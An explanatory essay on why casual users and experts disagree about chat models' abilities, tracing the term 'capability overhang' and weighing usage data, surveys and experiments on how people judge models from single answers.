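# Why casual users and experts disagree about what chat models can do

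## What does "capability overhang" mean?

A chat model is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. People who have tried such products disagree widely about what they can do. For example, a bookkeeper might ask the free version of ChatGPT one question about a tax rule, get an answer she knows is wrong and close the window. A programmer with a paid subscription might give it a folder of code and a description of a fault, leave it running for forty minutes and come back to a working repair. Both would say they have used ChatGPT, but she would think the technology is overrated, while he would think it will change his profession.

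The pair is invented, but the disagreement is real and older than ChatGPT. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay about models like GPT-3 (OpenAI's large language model of 2020), the writer complained that nearly everyone else seemed either too impressed by such systems or not impressed enough. One common explanation is that existing AI systems can do much more than most people get out of them. Writers on AI call this difference the capability overhang, though they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

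A few terms help describe how the bookkeeper's experience differed from the programmer's. The bookkeeper typed a prompt, which is the instructions and material a user gives a model. Many current models generate text to work through a problem before they answer. That text is made up of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and their number is a rough measure of effort. The programmer's product put the model inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so it could open files, run the code and try again. An agent is a model in a harness that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The model, tools and limits a user gets depend on the product's tier (free, paid or top-priced).

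Researchers mostly compare models rather than users, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is useful for ranking models that testers have run under their own conditions, but nobody can tell from it what the bookkeeper will get from a free account.

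### From idle hardware to undiscovered abilities

In early writing on the future of AI, "overhang" referred to computing power held in reserve. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives the standard definition, a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The worry was that change would be sudden, because a great many powerful systems could probably be running soon after the first. Powerful systems would start out rare if the software arrived while hardware was still expensive.

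The idea goes back to at least October 2012, when the discussion forum LessWrong had an entry on the subject, according to the revision history of its *Computing Overhang* page. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence*. The older term never had a settled meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post of March 2023, reports that its writer asked friends what the term meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thought this concept useless because arbitrarily good methods could train such a system on very little hardware, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to the methods available. The same objection applies to capability overhangs.

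The term moved closer to its present meaning in July 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, asked whether people could already build far more powerful AI and had failed to do so only because nobody realised it was possible. He thought the answer was probably yes, based on what large technology companies could afford. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together had very roughly $100 billion a year for research and capital spending, so they could easily fund a project a hundred times larger.

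Jones was writing about systems that nobody had built yet, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was concerned with systems already in use. By the end of 2022, he was arguing in his newsletter that current models were far more capable than people thought and that the techniques for exploring them were immature. The press was calling this idea "capability overhang". Clark himself had used the term by 22 March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4, in a remark collected on Willison's weblog in *4 items tagged "jackclark"*. He wrote that GPT-4, like GPT-3 before it, had a capability overhang, and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew "the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". He said people would discover it together over the following years, and that the full range of plausible misuses was therefore also unknown.

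Clark had reasons to expect hidden abilities. He co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which pointed out that developers can forecast fairly well how a model's overall performance will improve as they make it larger, but not which specific abilities it will have. There was also a good example. Researchers found that models often do much better on hard problems if the prompt asks them to write out their steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, points out that the paper describing it came 19 months after the one introducing GPT-3, so for a year and a half a publicly released model had been more capable than people believed.

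Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, brought the phrase to a business audience and changed its meaning. He was making the underlying argument by September 2024, when he told investors that it still took real work to make something valuable out of a "bag of capabilities" (transcript in Microsoft's *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology*, 2024). In December 2025, he told founders that they sat on a "gigantic capability overhang" and should start building instead of waiting for better models (Bishop, *Microsoft CTO to AI startups*, 2025). Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, an account of a talk he gave on 1 June 2026, wrongly credits Scott with having "dubbed" the phenomenon. Clark had published the same words more than three years earlier.

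The term's meaning changed between Clark and Scott, and that matters more than who gets credit for it. Clark's overhang is made up of abilities that nobody has found, whereas Scott's is largely abilities that informed people already know about but most applications don't use. More testing would shrink Clark's overhang. Shrinking Scott's would take product design, organisational changes and a good deal of what he calls plumbing. In the June talk he also warned against assuming that better models will bring fast deployment everywhere.

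### OpenAI's definitions

In January 2026 OpenAI made "capability overhang" a theme of its public policy work and defined it in more than one way. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published on 18 January, described the overhang as the gap between what current AI systems can do and the value that most people, firms and countries are "actually capturing from them". OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report for governments released three days later, instead defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and "how typical users are using ...".

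The value people get from a model doesn't always match how much of its capability they use. The report profiles Fleurique Franke, a Dutch general practitioner with two clinics and about 4,300 patients, who set up customised versions of ChatGPT to draft replies to patients from national guidelines. OpenAI says this saves her an estimated third of her time, which is a lot of value from a task that may demand quite little of the model. Conversely, an office could use advanced capabilities to run agents all day and get no value because nobody reads the reports they produce. Scott made a similar point in June, when he warned developers that using AI to create a lot of activity does not make the activity valuable.

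A third wording appeared alongside the report, in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote of an overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". This definition describes a gap between groups of people, so there would be no overhang if everyone used the tools equally poorly.

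The report's main measurement fits Osborne's wording better than it fits the report's own definition, because it again compares users with other users. OpenAI found that heavy subscribers use seven times as many reasoning tokens as typical subscribers. It concedes in a footnote that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the "true capability ceiling" of the tools. OpenAI returned to the version about value in a later paper, *The participation economy*.

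The tone has changed along with the definitions. Bostrom and Jones treated an overhang as a reason for alarm, and Clark treated it as at least a reason for caution. OpenAI treats it mainly as an economic opportunity, and its proposed remedy is wider and deeper use of products it sells. That commercial interest is a reason to check which gap a given piece of evidence concerns, though it doesn't make the claim false. Some critics charge that the phrase excuses weak products.

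### Three gaps

The overhang can be split into parts. In an invented example, a typical user has some reason to want each of 100 tasks done. A model does 25 of them as people typically use it and 60 with the best methods known today. It could do 80 with methods that nobody has found yet. A sceptic believes it can do 15, and an enthusiast believes it can do 90.

| Gap | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
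| Elicitation gap | best attainable minus best known | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Usage gap | best known minus typical use | 60 − 25 = 35 |
| Perception gap, sceptic | belief minus best known | 15 − 60 = −45 |
| Perception gap, enthusiast | belief minus best known | 90 − 60 = +30 |

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools, settings and computing time. Clark's overhang is the 20 tasks. Scott's is close to the 35. The definition in OpenAI's report is also close to the 35 if "what AI tools can do" means what they can do by known methods, but the figure is 55 if it means the ceiling. The definition about value doesn't fit in the table because the table counts tasks, and the 25 that people already get done might be worth more than the other 75, or hardly anything.

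We know the 80 only because the example is invented. In practice, researchers learn that an elicitation gap existed when someone finds a better method, and that shows only the gap's minimum size. The 80 also depends on which methods count. A person who gives the model a hint at every step, or trains it further on the tasks being tested, can push the number almost as high as they like, and at some point the credit belongs to the person. Hardware overhangs have the same problem. A claim that a model "can" do something is incomplete until the speaker says with what help, at what cost and how reliably.

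A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests a way to estimate the size of the overhang. It starts with the kinds of task on which developers train models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Such training should bring out most of what a model can do on those tasks. One can then assume, conservatively, that with better elicitation the model would do as well on messier work whose results are hard to check, and treat the shortfall on that work as a rough upper limit on the elicitation gap. If a model completed 75 of 100 well-specified programming tasks and 60 of 100 messy ones, the gap on the messy ones would be about 15 tasks at most. The contributor's best guess is that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. The reasoning seems sensible, but it assumes that training leaves little untapped ability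 on the tasks it covers. The limit is too low if that assumption is wrong, and the true gap is smaller than the limit if the messy tasks are simply harder.

The three gaps have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An elicitation gap exists because even specialists do not know how to get the best from a model, and it closes through experiment. A usage gap can come from price, a weak tier, lack of skill, an employer's rules or lack of interest. Teaching people closes some of the usage gap, but better products can close more because they spare users the need to learn. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning was once a specialist's trick, but developers later trained models to do it unprompted.

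A perception gap is a matter of evidence. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) warns that brief interactions with these models are often misleading. Someone misled by one bad answer needs better evidence before a training course will appeal to her, and an enthusiast who overestimates the models needs better evidence too. But correcting a belief may not change what someone does, since a user can know that a model can write software and have no software to write.

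Narrowing one gap can widen another. Suppose someone discovers a method that raises the best known performance from 60 tasks to 70. The elicitation gap falls from 20 to 10, but the usage gap stays at 45, up from 35, until ordinary users pick up the method. The sceptic's error grows from 45 tasks to 55 and the enthusiast's shrinks from 30 to 20, although neither has changed their mind.

The bookkeeper may still be right about what the model can do for her, even if she is wrong about the other tasks. The model fails 40 of the 100 tasks with every known method, and hers may be among them. The programmer's tasks may all be among the other 60. If so, he is right about his code and wrong only to assume that the bookkeeper's ledgers must be just as easy for the model.

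## How far apart are skilled use, ordinary use and public belief?

To measure the gap between skilled and ordinary use directly, researchers would have to collect the tasks people want done, try each one with the best known methods, and compare the results with what those people got on their own. The available evidence is less direct. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how heavily customers use their products and how often conversations go well, and pollsters have asked the public and specialists what AI can do now or will soon be able to do. The amount of use varies enormously from person to person, far more than measured success does. The public and specialists disagree mostly about what AI will do in the future.

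### How much effort subscribers get from ChatGPT

OpenAI found that heavy users of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, use seven times as many reasoning tokens as typical users. It compared subscribers at the 95th percentile of use with the median subscriber. OpenAI chose Plus because everyone on it automatically gets the same reasoning models and tools, so price and access can't explain the difference.

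Heavy users send more messages and use almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. If the same people lead on both counts, they send roughly two and a half times as many messages as the median subscriber. The average OpenAI employee uses even more reasoning tokens, 15 times as many as the typical Plus user and more than five times as many per message. That count covers only ChatGPT, not Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or the other tools that its engineers and researchers mainly use.

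A ratio like this doesn't show that the median user is missing anything. People differ many times over in how far they drive, and that doesn't mean the median driver is underusing the car. The size of the ratio also depends on which percentile OpenAI compared with the median. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often fits data on consumption, a ratio of seven at the 95th percentile implies about four and a half at the 90th and nearly sixteen at the 99th. On that assumption, roughly one Plus subscriber in a hundred already uses ChatGPT as heavily as the average OpenAI employee does. OpenAI's report gives no distribution to check this against, so these figures are only an illustration.

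The comparison leaves out free accounts like the bookkeeper's and the more expensive Pro plan. OpenAI argues that leaving out Pro makes its estimate conservative, since many of the most advanced users have it. It also concedes that people who pay for Plus in poorer countries, where $20 is a larger share of income, may be unusually keen. Adding free users would probably widen the gap, but some of the increase would come from differences between the free and paid products.

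OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, come closer to measuring the usage gap defined earlier, because they cover known abilities that people have access to but don't use. Among users active in a given month, whose employers had already paid for the product, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. "Never used" is a crude measure, because someone who tried reasoning once by accident counts as a user, and a lawyer who has no spreadsheets has no reason to try data analysis. The reasoning figure is probably the most informative, since nearly every office job involves a hard question now and then.

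### How often experienced users succeed

Anthropic (2026) came closer to measuring results in *Learning curves*, published in March. The company sampled 1 million conversations with its Claude models from a week in February, drawn from its consumer website, Claude.ai, and its API, which developers use to connect Claude to their own software. It then compared how often conversations succeeded for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and for everyone else.

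The experienced group succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. But the two groups bring different requests. Requests about AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for startups were among those whose users had, on average, been using it longest, while the newest users tended to want haikus, sports scores and ideas for party food. So Anthropic compared people within narrow categories of task, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and the difference fell to about 3 points. When it also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the difference was about 4 points. Anthropic's summary describes a "10% higher success rate", which must be a relative figure but is easy to misread as 10 percentage points.

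Anthropic had Claude judge which conversations had succeeded and did not ask the users. This is a real weakness for this question, because disappointed people often don't say so. The bookkeeper's transcript, for example, may look like a question followed by a helpful reply. Experienced users probably leave more evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that they were 8.7 points less likely to simply hand Claude an instruction and far more likely to work through a task in several rounds. Corrections in a conversation give Claude more evidence to judge by, which could make the measured gap larger or smaller.

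People who had quit are also missing, and their absence could produce a gap of this size even if nobody got better at using Claude. Suppose 100 people start using it for the same kind of task. Half have material that suits the model and succeed 70% of the time, while the other half succeed 60% of the time, so newcomers average 65%. Over the next six months nobody learns anything, but 40 people from the second group give up. The 60 who remain average just over 68%, about 3 points higher than a new group of newcomers.

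Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says its controls rule out simple versions of the objection, such as the idea that long-standing users merely bring different kinds of task. They do, but they can't account for differences between people who bring the same kind of task, as in the example. Learning plausibly explains some of the 4 points. To find out how much, someone would have to follow the same people over time or run an experiment. Anthropic's next edition, in June 2026, did not repeat the comparison.

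### Why seven times the effort can go with four points of success

The two figures cover different groups of users, so dividing one by the other can't show that most of the effort is wasted. OpenAI selected the heaviest users by consumption, while Anthropic's experienced group includes everyone who signed up at least six months earlier and still uses Claude, even people who ask it for a recipe twice a month. The reports don't give the success rate of OpenAI's heavy users or the number of tokens Anthropic's experienced users consume.

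But both figures could be right even for the same people, because a success rate doesn't reflect how much someone attempts. Suppose a typical user has 20 conversations a month and 13 of them succeed, a rate of 65%. A heavy user with 50 conversations and a rate of 69% has 34 or 35 successes. Her success rate, which is Anthropic's kind of measure, is only 4 points higher, but she has got more than two and a half times as much done.

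Tasks also differ in how many tokens they need. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) counted all the text that Claude processed and generated in work conversations, a broader measure than OpenAI's. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Building an app therefore used roughly fifteen times as many tokens as an explanation, though both are ordinary requests and both might succeed. A person who mostly wants explanations will look like a light user by token count, however well she uses the model.

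Anthropic found that conversations tend to use more tokens when the work is more valuable, which it estimated from the wages of people who normally do each task. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about two and a half times as many tokens. But the relationship was loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer can be very valuable to someone who needs to know whether two drugs are safe together.

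Token use can also rise when things go badly, as when someone asks for the same repair four times because the first three attempts failed. Output that nobody has time to read has become a practical problem at Anthropic, whose staff are among the heaviest users anywhere. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The researchers also found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so at least some of the agents' work was presumably useful.

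Anthropic's March figures give less support than one might expect to another common explanation, that skilled users attempt harder work, which holds their success rate down. Comparing people within the same kind of task reduced experienced users' advantage over newcomers from 5 points to 3. It should have increased the advantage if experienced users had chosen kinds of task at which Claude fails more often. Overall, their mix of tasks was slightly more likely to succeed than the newcomers' mix.

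Any extra difficulty must therefore lie mainly within the categories. A "financial analysis" task, for example, might involve calculating a single ratio or valuing a whole company. Some indirect evidence comes from Anthropic, which estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt. The estimate rose by almost a year for every additional year since the user signed up. But a prompt full of technical vocabulary isn't necessarily hard for a model, and the estimate mixes differences within categories with differences between them.

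Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps to separate some of these explanations. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each person's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to follow. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert.

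That is another fivefold difference in effort, but most of it goes with what experts work on and which models they use. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale went with 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to a little over 60%. Choosing valuable work is arguably part of the skill, though, in which case the adjustment removes some of what it should measure.

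The difference in success depended heavily on how strict the test was. People rated intermediate or better achieved at least partial success in 91–92% of sessions, about a fifth more often than novices (77%). They achieved what Anthropic classed as verified success, which required hard evidence such as software that passed its tests, in 28–33% of sessions, about twice as often as novices (15%). The 4-point difference in *Learning curves* came from a single verdict of success or failure, so it could easily miss larger differences in the quality of the results.

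The coding study has its own weakness because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A smooth session may make the user look more expert than she is, which would make the link between expertise and success partly circular. The requirement for hard evidence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

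### What the public and specialists expect

These usage figures don't measure what people believe. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, is the most detailed recent comparison of beliefs. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August and weighted the answers to represent the country, while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. Anthropic's staff are an odd sample of experts. They use the technology all day, but people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job there, and the company's value depends on others sharing that expectation.

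The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Its questions used a measure from the research organisation METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. At the time of the survey, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability.

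The table orders some of the answers from the present to the more distant future. It also uses figures on the October study from *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid.

| Question | Public | Specialists | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI already carry out a full scientific study as a professional would? | about a quarter say yes | about a quarter of Anthropic staff say yes | TecnoAndroid |
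| How long a task will AI do with 80% reliability by the end of 2026? | 3 hours | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Will AI carry out a scientific study by itself by 2027? | 38% say yes | about 90% of Anthropic staff say yes | TecnoAndroid |
| When will AI do 8-hour tasks with 80% reliability? | 2037 | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute |
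| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% say yes | 91% of Anthropic staff say yes | Sacher and colleagues |
| How much of your own work will AI be able to do by 2030? | 28% | 75% (Anthropic staff) | NDTV |

The two groups nearly agree about the present and the next few months, but disagree about later periods. This fits poorly with the idea that the public simply hasn't noticed what AI can do. The perception gap, as defined earlier, concerns what models can do now, and on the table's only question about the present, people who build the models and people who mostly don't gave about the same answer. TecnoAndroid notes that their views of the present were closest on complex tasks, so they may differ more on simple ones.

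Agreement between the groups doesn't mean either is right. If current systems can't carry out a full study to a professional standard, about a quarter of the public and about a quarter of Anthropic's staff overestimate them. If they can, most people in both groups underestimate them. Either way, a substantial number of people in each group are wrong, and an average wouldn't show this. People may also have answered differently partly because they had different ideas of what a professional study involves.

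The public's two answers to the Forecasting Research Institute can both be right only if progress slows abruptly after 2026. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 by the end of 2026 would be a doubling within the year. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half further doublings, yet the median member of the public doesn't expect that until 2037. OpenAI's January report gave a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks AI can do. At that rate, AI would reach the eight-hour mark in late 2027, before any of the three groups' median dates. The trend could break, and many people may expect it to.

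Another possible reason for the late date is that people who think something will never happen can push the median later. In the October study, between 19% and 40% of US adults, depending on the task, said that AI would never manage it. At Anthropic the share was at most 2%. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people answer "never" and the other 70 give a year. The group's median is then around the 50th-earliest of those 70 dates, well towards the slow end. A late median may therefore reflect a minority who reject the idea altogether more than a general belief in slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents were different people answering a different question, so this may not be what happened there.

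The specialists also disagree with each other. Superforecasters expect eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the AI experts do. Since they are chosen for their forecasting record and have no obvious stake in AI companies, their answer is some evidence that the public's date is too late. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were right, since they answered different questions and were more confident than almost anyone. Public opinion may be changing. Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question in September with 7,613 adults, and 44% said yes, up from 39% the month before.

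### Does using AI more often change what people believe?

People who use AI regularly expect more of it. The October survey asked about eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. According to TecnoAndroid, 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to be able to do at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, the figure was 96%.

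Regular use explains only a small part of the gap between the public's estimates and those of Anthropic's staff. Americans who work in computing, engineering and science estimated that AI would be able to do 33% of their work. Regular users among them said 40%, still far below the 75% that Anthropic's staff gave. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to the models explained the gap, insiders should also rate today's systems more highly than outsiders do, and on the hard tasks their ratings are barely higher. The argument is good but not conclusive, because someone who has watched several generations of models come out might agree with an outsider about the latest one and still have better grounds for judging how fast they improve.

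Staff may also be extrapolating from better experiences with AI. On tasks that suit it, 59% of staff said it cuts the time needed to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. These are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong, so they are better evidence of why staff are optimistic than of how much time AI saves them.

In its June survey, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their recent sessions. The more often people handed whole tasks to Claude, the larger the share of their work they thought AI could already do alone. People who used Claude more for work, or did more of their sessions in Claude Code, also gave higher estimates. Anthropic points out that delegating may show people what the model can finish, but people who already think highly of it may also be more willing to delegate. The survey excluded anyone with fewer than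 five recent sessions, so it can't show what a person concludes from a single try.

These users showed the opposite pattern from the public and Anthropic's staff. They disagreed about how much of their work AI can do today but expected similar progress over the next year, whatever their occupation. The difference probably comes from the questions. People know their own jobs in detail, and jobs differ in how well they suit a model. Hardly anyone has run an entire scientific study with AI, so answers to that question may reflect general impressions more than experience.

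The June survey also gives a rough check on whether users overrate or underrate AI. For each occupation, Anthropic compared users' estimates with the share of tasks it had seen people do with Claude and the share a language model could do in theory. The estimates generally fell between the two, so users seem to overrate AI when judged against actual use and underrate it when judged against the theoretical figure. Neither comparison is conclusive, because people may not have tried tasks that Claude would do well, and the theoretical figure is an upper bound, so it is weak evidence of what a model does reliably in an ordinary office.

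Respondents with at least 15 years in work put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, the experienced respondents tended to mention judgement, knowledge of the particular situation, and dealing with people. Anthropic suggests that they have built up knowledge that is hard for a model to imitate. Newcomers may also overrate the model because they can't yet spot its mistakes, or their higher estimates may be right because beginners get the routine work.

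## Why does a single try mislead?

Everyone in Anthropic's June survey had used Claude in at least five recent sessions, while the bookkeeper has asked one question and got one wrong answer. She has to judge from that answer what else a chat model could do for her, and she probably does it the way she would with a person. An accountant who gets a simple tax rule wrong is likely to get harder ones wrong too. A chat model's mistake on a simple question is much weaker evidence that it will fail on harder ones, though it is still some evidence.

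### What people conclude from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tried to measure this kind of inference. They write b(x | f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person sees how the model answers a different question, x′, her belief about x becomes b(x | x′, f). They call the rule by which she updates her belief the human generalization function. Suppose the bookkeeper thought there was a 70% chance that the model could draft a letter to a client, then lowered that to 40% after she saw it get the tax rule wrong. Then b(x | f) is 0.7 and b(x | x′, f) is 0.4.

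These beliefs matter because users choose what to ask a model, while a benchmark's questions are fixed. The bookkeeper will give a model only the jobs she expects it to do well, so her results depend on her expectations as well as on the model. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can therefore do worse in use than a rival, even if it can answer every question the rival can and more.

In one example, a model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, even though students learn that first. People who try the first model find out what it can do and use it only for arithmetic, but people who see the second handle multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do any mathematics.

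Say there are ten questions of each kind. The user of the arithmetic model asks ten questions and gets ten right answers. The user of the more capable model asks all thirty and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones, and she trusts the wrong ones too. She has twice as many right answers, but if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

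To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey. Participants saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question, and gave a new estimate for the original one. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, and ranged from law and mathematics to puzzles meant to be hard for models.

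When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. Learning that a model knows about a sitcom, for example, tells people nothing about its arithmetic. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and weighted the survey towards those. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT picked the one that did about 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the model had answered correctly was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's generalisations are therefore fairly predictable from the questions themselves.

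Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. For randomly drawn pairs of questions, BERT estimated an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. A right answer to a basic question about colours did little to change people's belief that the model could handle a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to revise it. The bookkeeper's reaction seems quite ordinary given these results.

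But where mistakes have serious consequences, Vafa and colleagues found that people trusted the largest models too much. They compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They scored each belief b as yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and α sets how much the wrong answers count. The score is higher when b is high for a correct answer or low for a wrong one. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

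When α is 1, which represents a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. When α is 99, which represents a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. After seeing the larger models get something right, people expected too much of them on other questions. For example, the largest Llama-2 model solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions, then failed another with almost the same wording.

 

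That ranking is weak evidence. The gap between best and worst is just over one point on a scale of 100, the ranking is based on 500 sampled pairs and estimated beliefs, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. The result doesn't show that people overtrust today's models, but it suggests that the same habit of mind could make one person a sceptic and another an enthusiast, depending on which answer each saw first.

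### Why easy mistakes look so bad

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that the habit comes from what they call human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. Difficulty is a good guide to ability among humans. Someone who can't add fractions can rarely do calculus, so failing an easy problem reveals more about a person's ability than failing a hard one.

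One study gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

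Participants used it as a guide anyway. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy ones and underestimated it on the hard ones. They expected a randomly chosen person's success rate to fall more steeply, from 85% to 30%.

Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants one of ChatGPT's successes or failures and asked them to revise a prediction about a different, hard problem. Failures on easy problems lowered people's estimates only slightly more than failures on hard ones. The regression results imply a difference of about 5 percentage points between a typical easy failure and a typical hard one. Difficulty mattered more in this experiment when ChatGPT succeeded, with a difference of about 13 points. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this may be partly because the problem people were predicting was also hard and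 so resembled the hard problem they had just seen ChatGPT solve.

Their field experiment, which gives stronger evidence about mistakes, used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each query to a prepared question with a human-checked answer, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers recruited 905 parents and prospective parents in the United States and showed each five real exchanges, three with useful answers and then two with useless ones.

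Half the participants saw answers that misunderstood the question in ways a person might, and the other half saw answers with stranger misunderstandings. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on brands of baby food is equally useless and much odder. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally unhelpful.

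People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the odd mistakes than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. The researchers then offered everyone a link either to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey's link was chosen by 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen odd ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) asked Dewey a question. Because so few people did, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

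This is close to a direct test of how a bad answer puts people off a chatbot, but the participants were reading other people's conversations and had already seen three good answers. The bookkeeper had seen only a bad one, so she might well react more strongly. On the other hand, Dewey doesn't compose its own answers as ChatGPT does. It's also reasonable to suspect that a system that confuses car seats with baby food will confuse other things. That suspicion would be wrong about Dewey, since users rate a large majority of its answers as very useful, but the participants had little way of knowing that.

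### The jagged frontier

Projection does harm mostly because the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. People commonly call this mismatch the jagged frontier, meaning the uneven boundary of what a model can do, which results partly from how developers train it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, introduced the term for a pattern in which AI improves people's work on some tasks and worsens it on others that seem about as hard, even within the same job. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

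The study was an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports that on 18 tasks in developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

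Other consultants had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with material from interviews. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the correct answer. In the two groups with AI, 60% and 70.6% did, an average drop of 19 percentage points. MIT Sloan reports that even these highly skilled workers didn't find it obvious which tasks GPT-4 could handle.

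A consultant who worked on the product launch and one who worked on the business case could therefore disagree about GPT-4, as the programmer and the bookkeeper do about ChatGPT, and each would be right about their own task.

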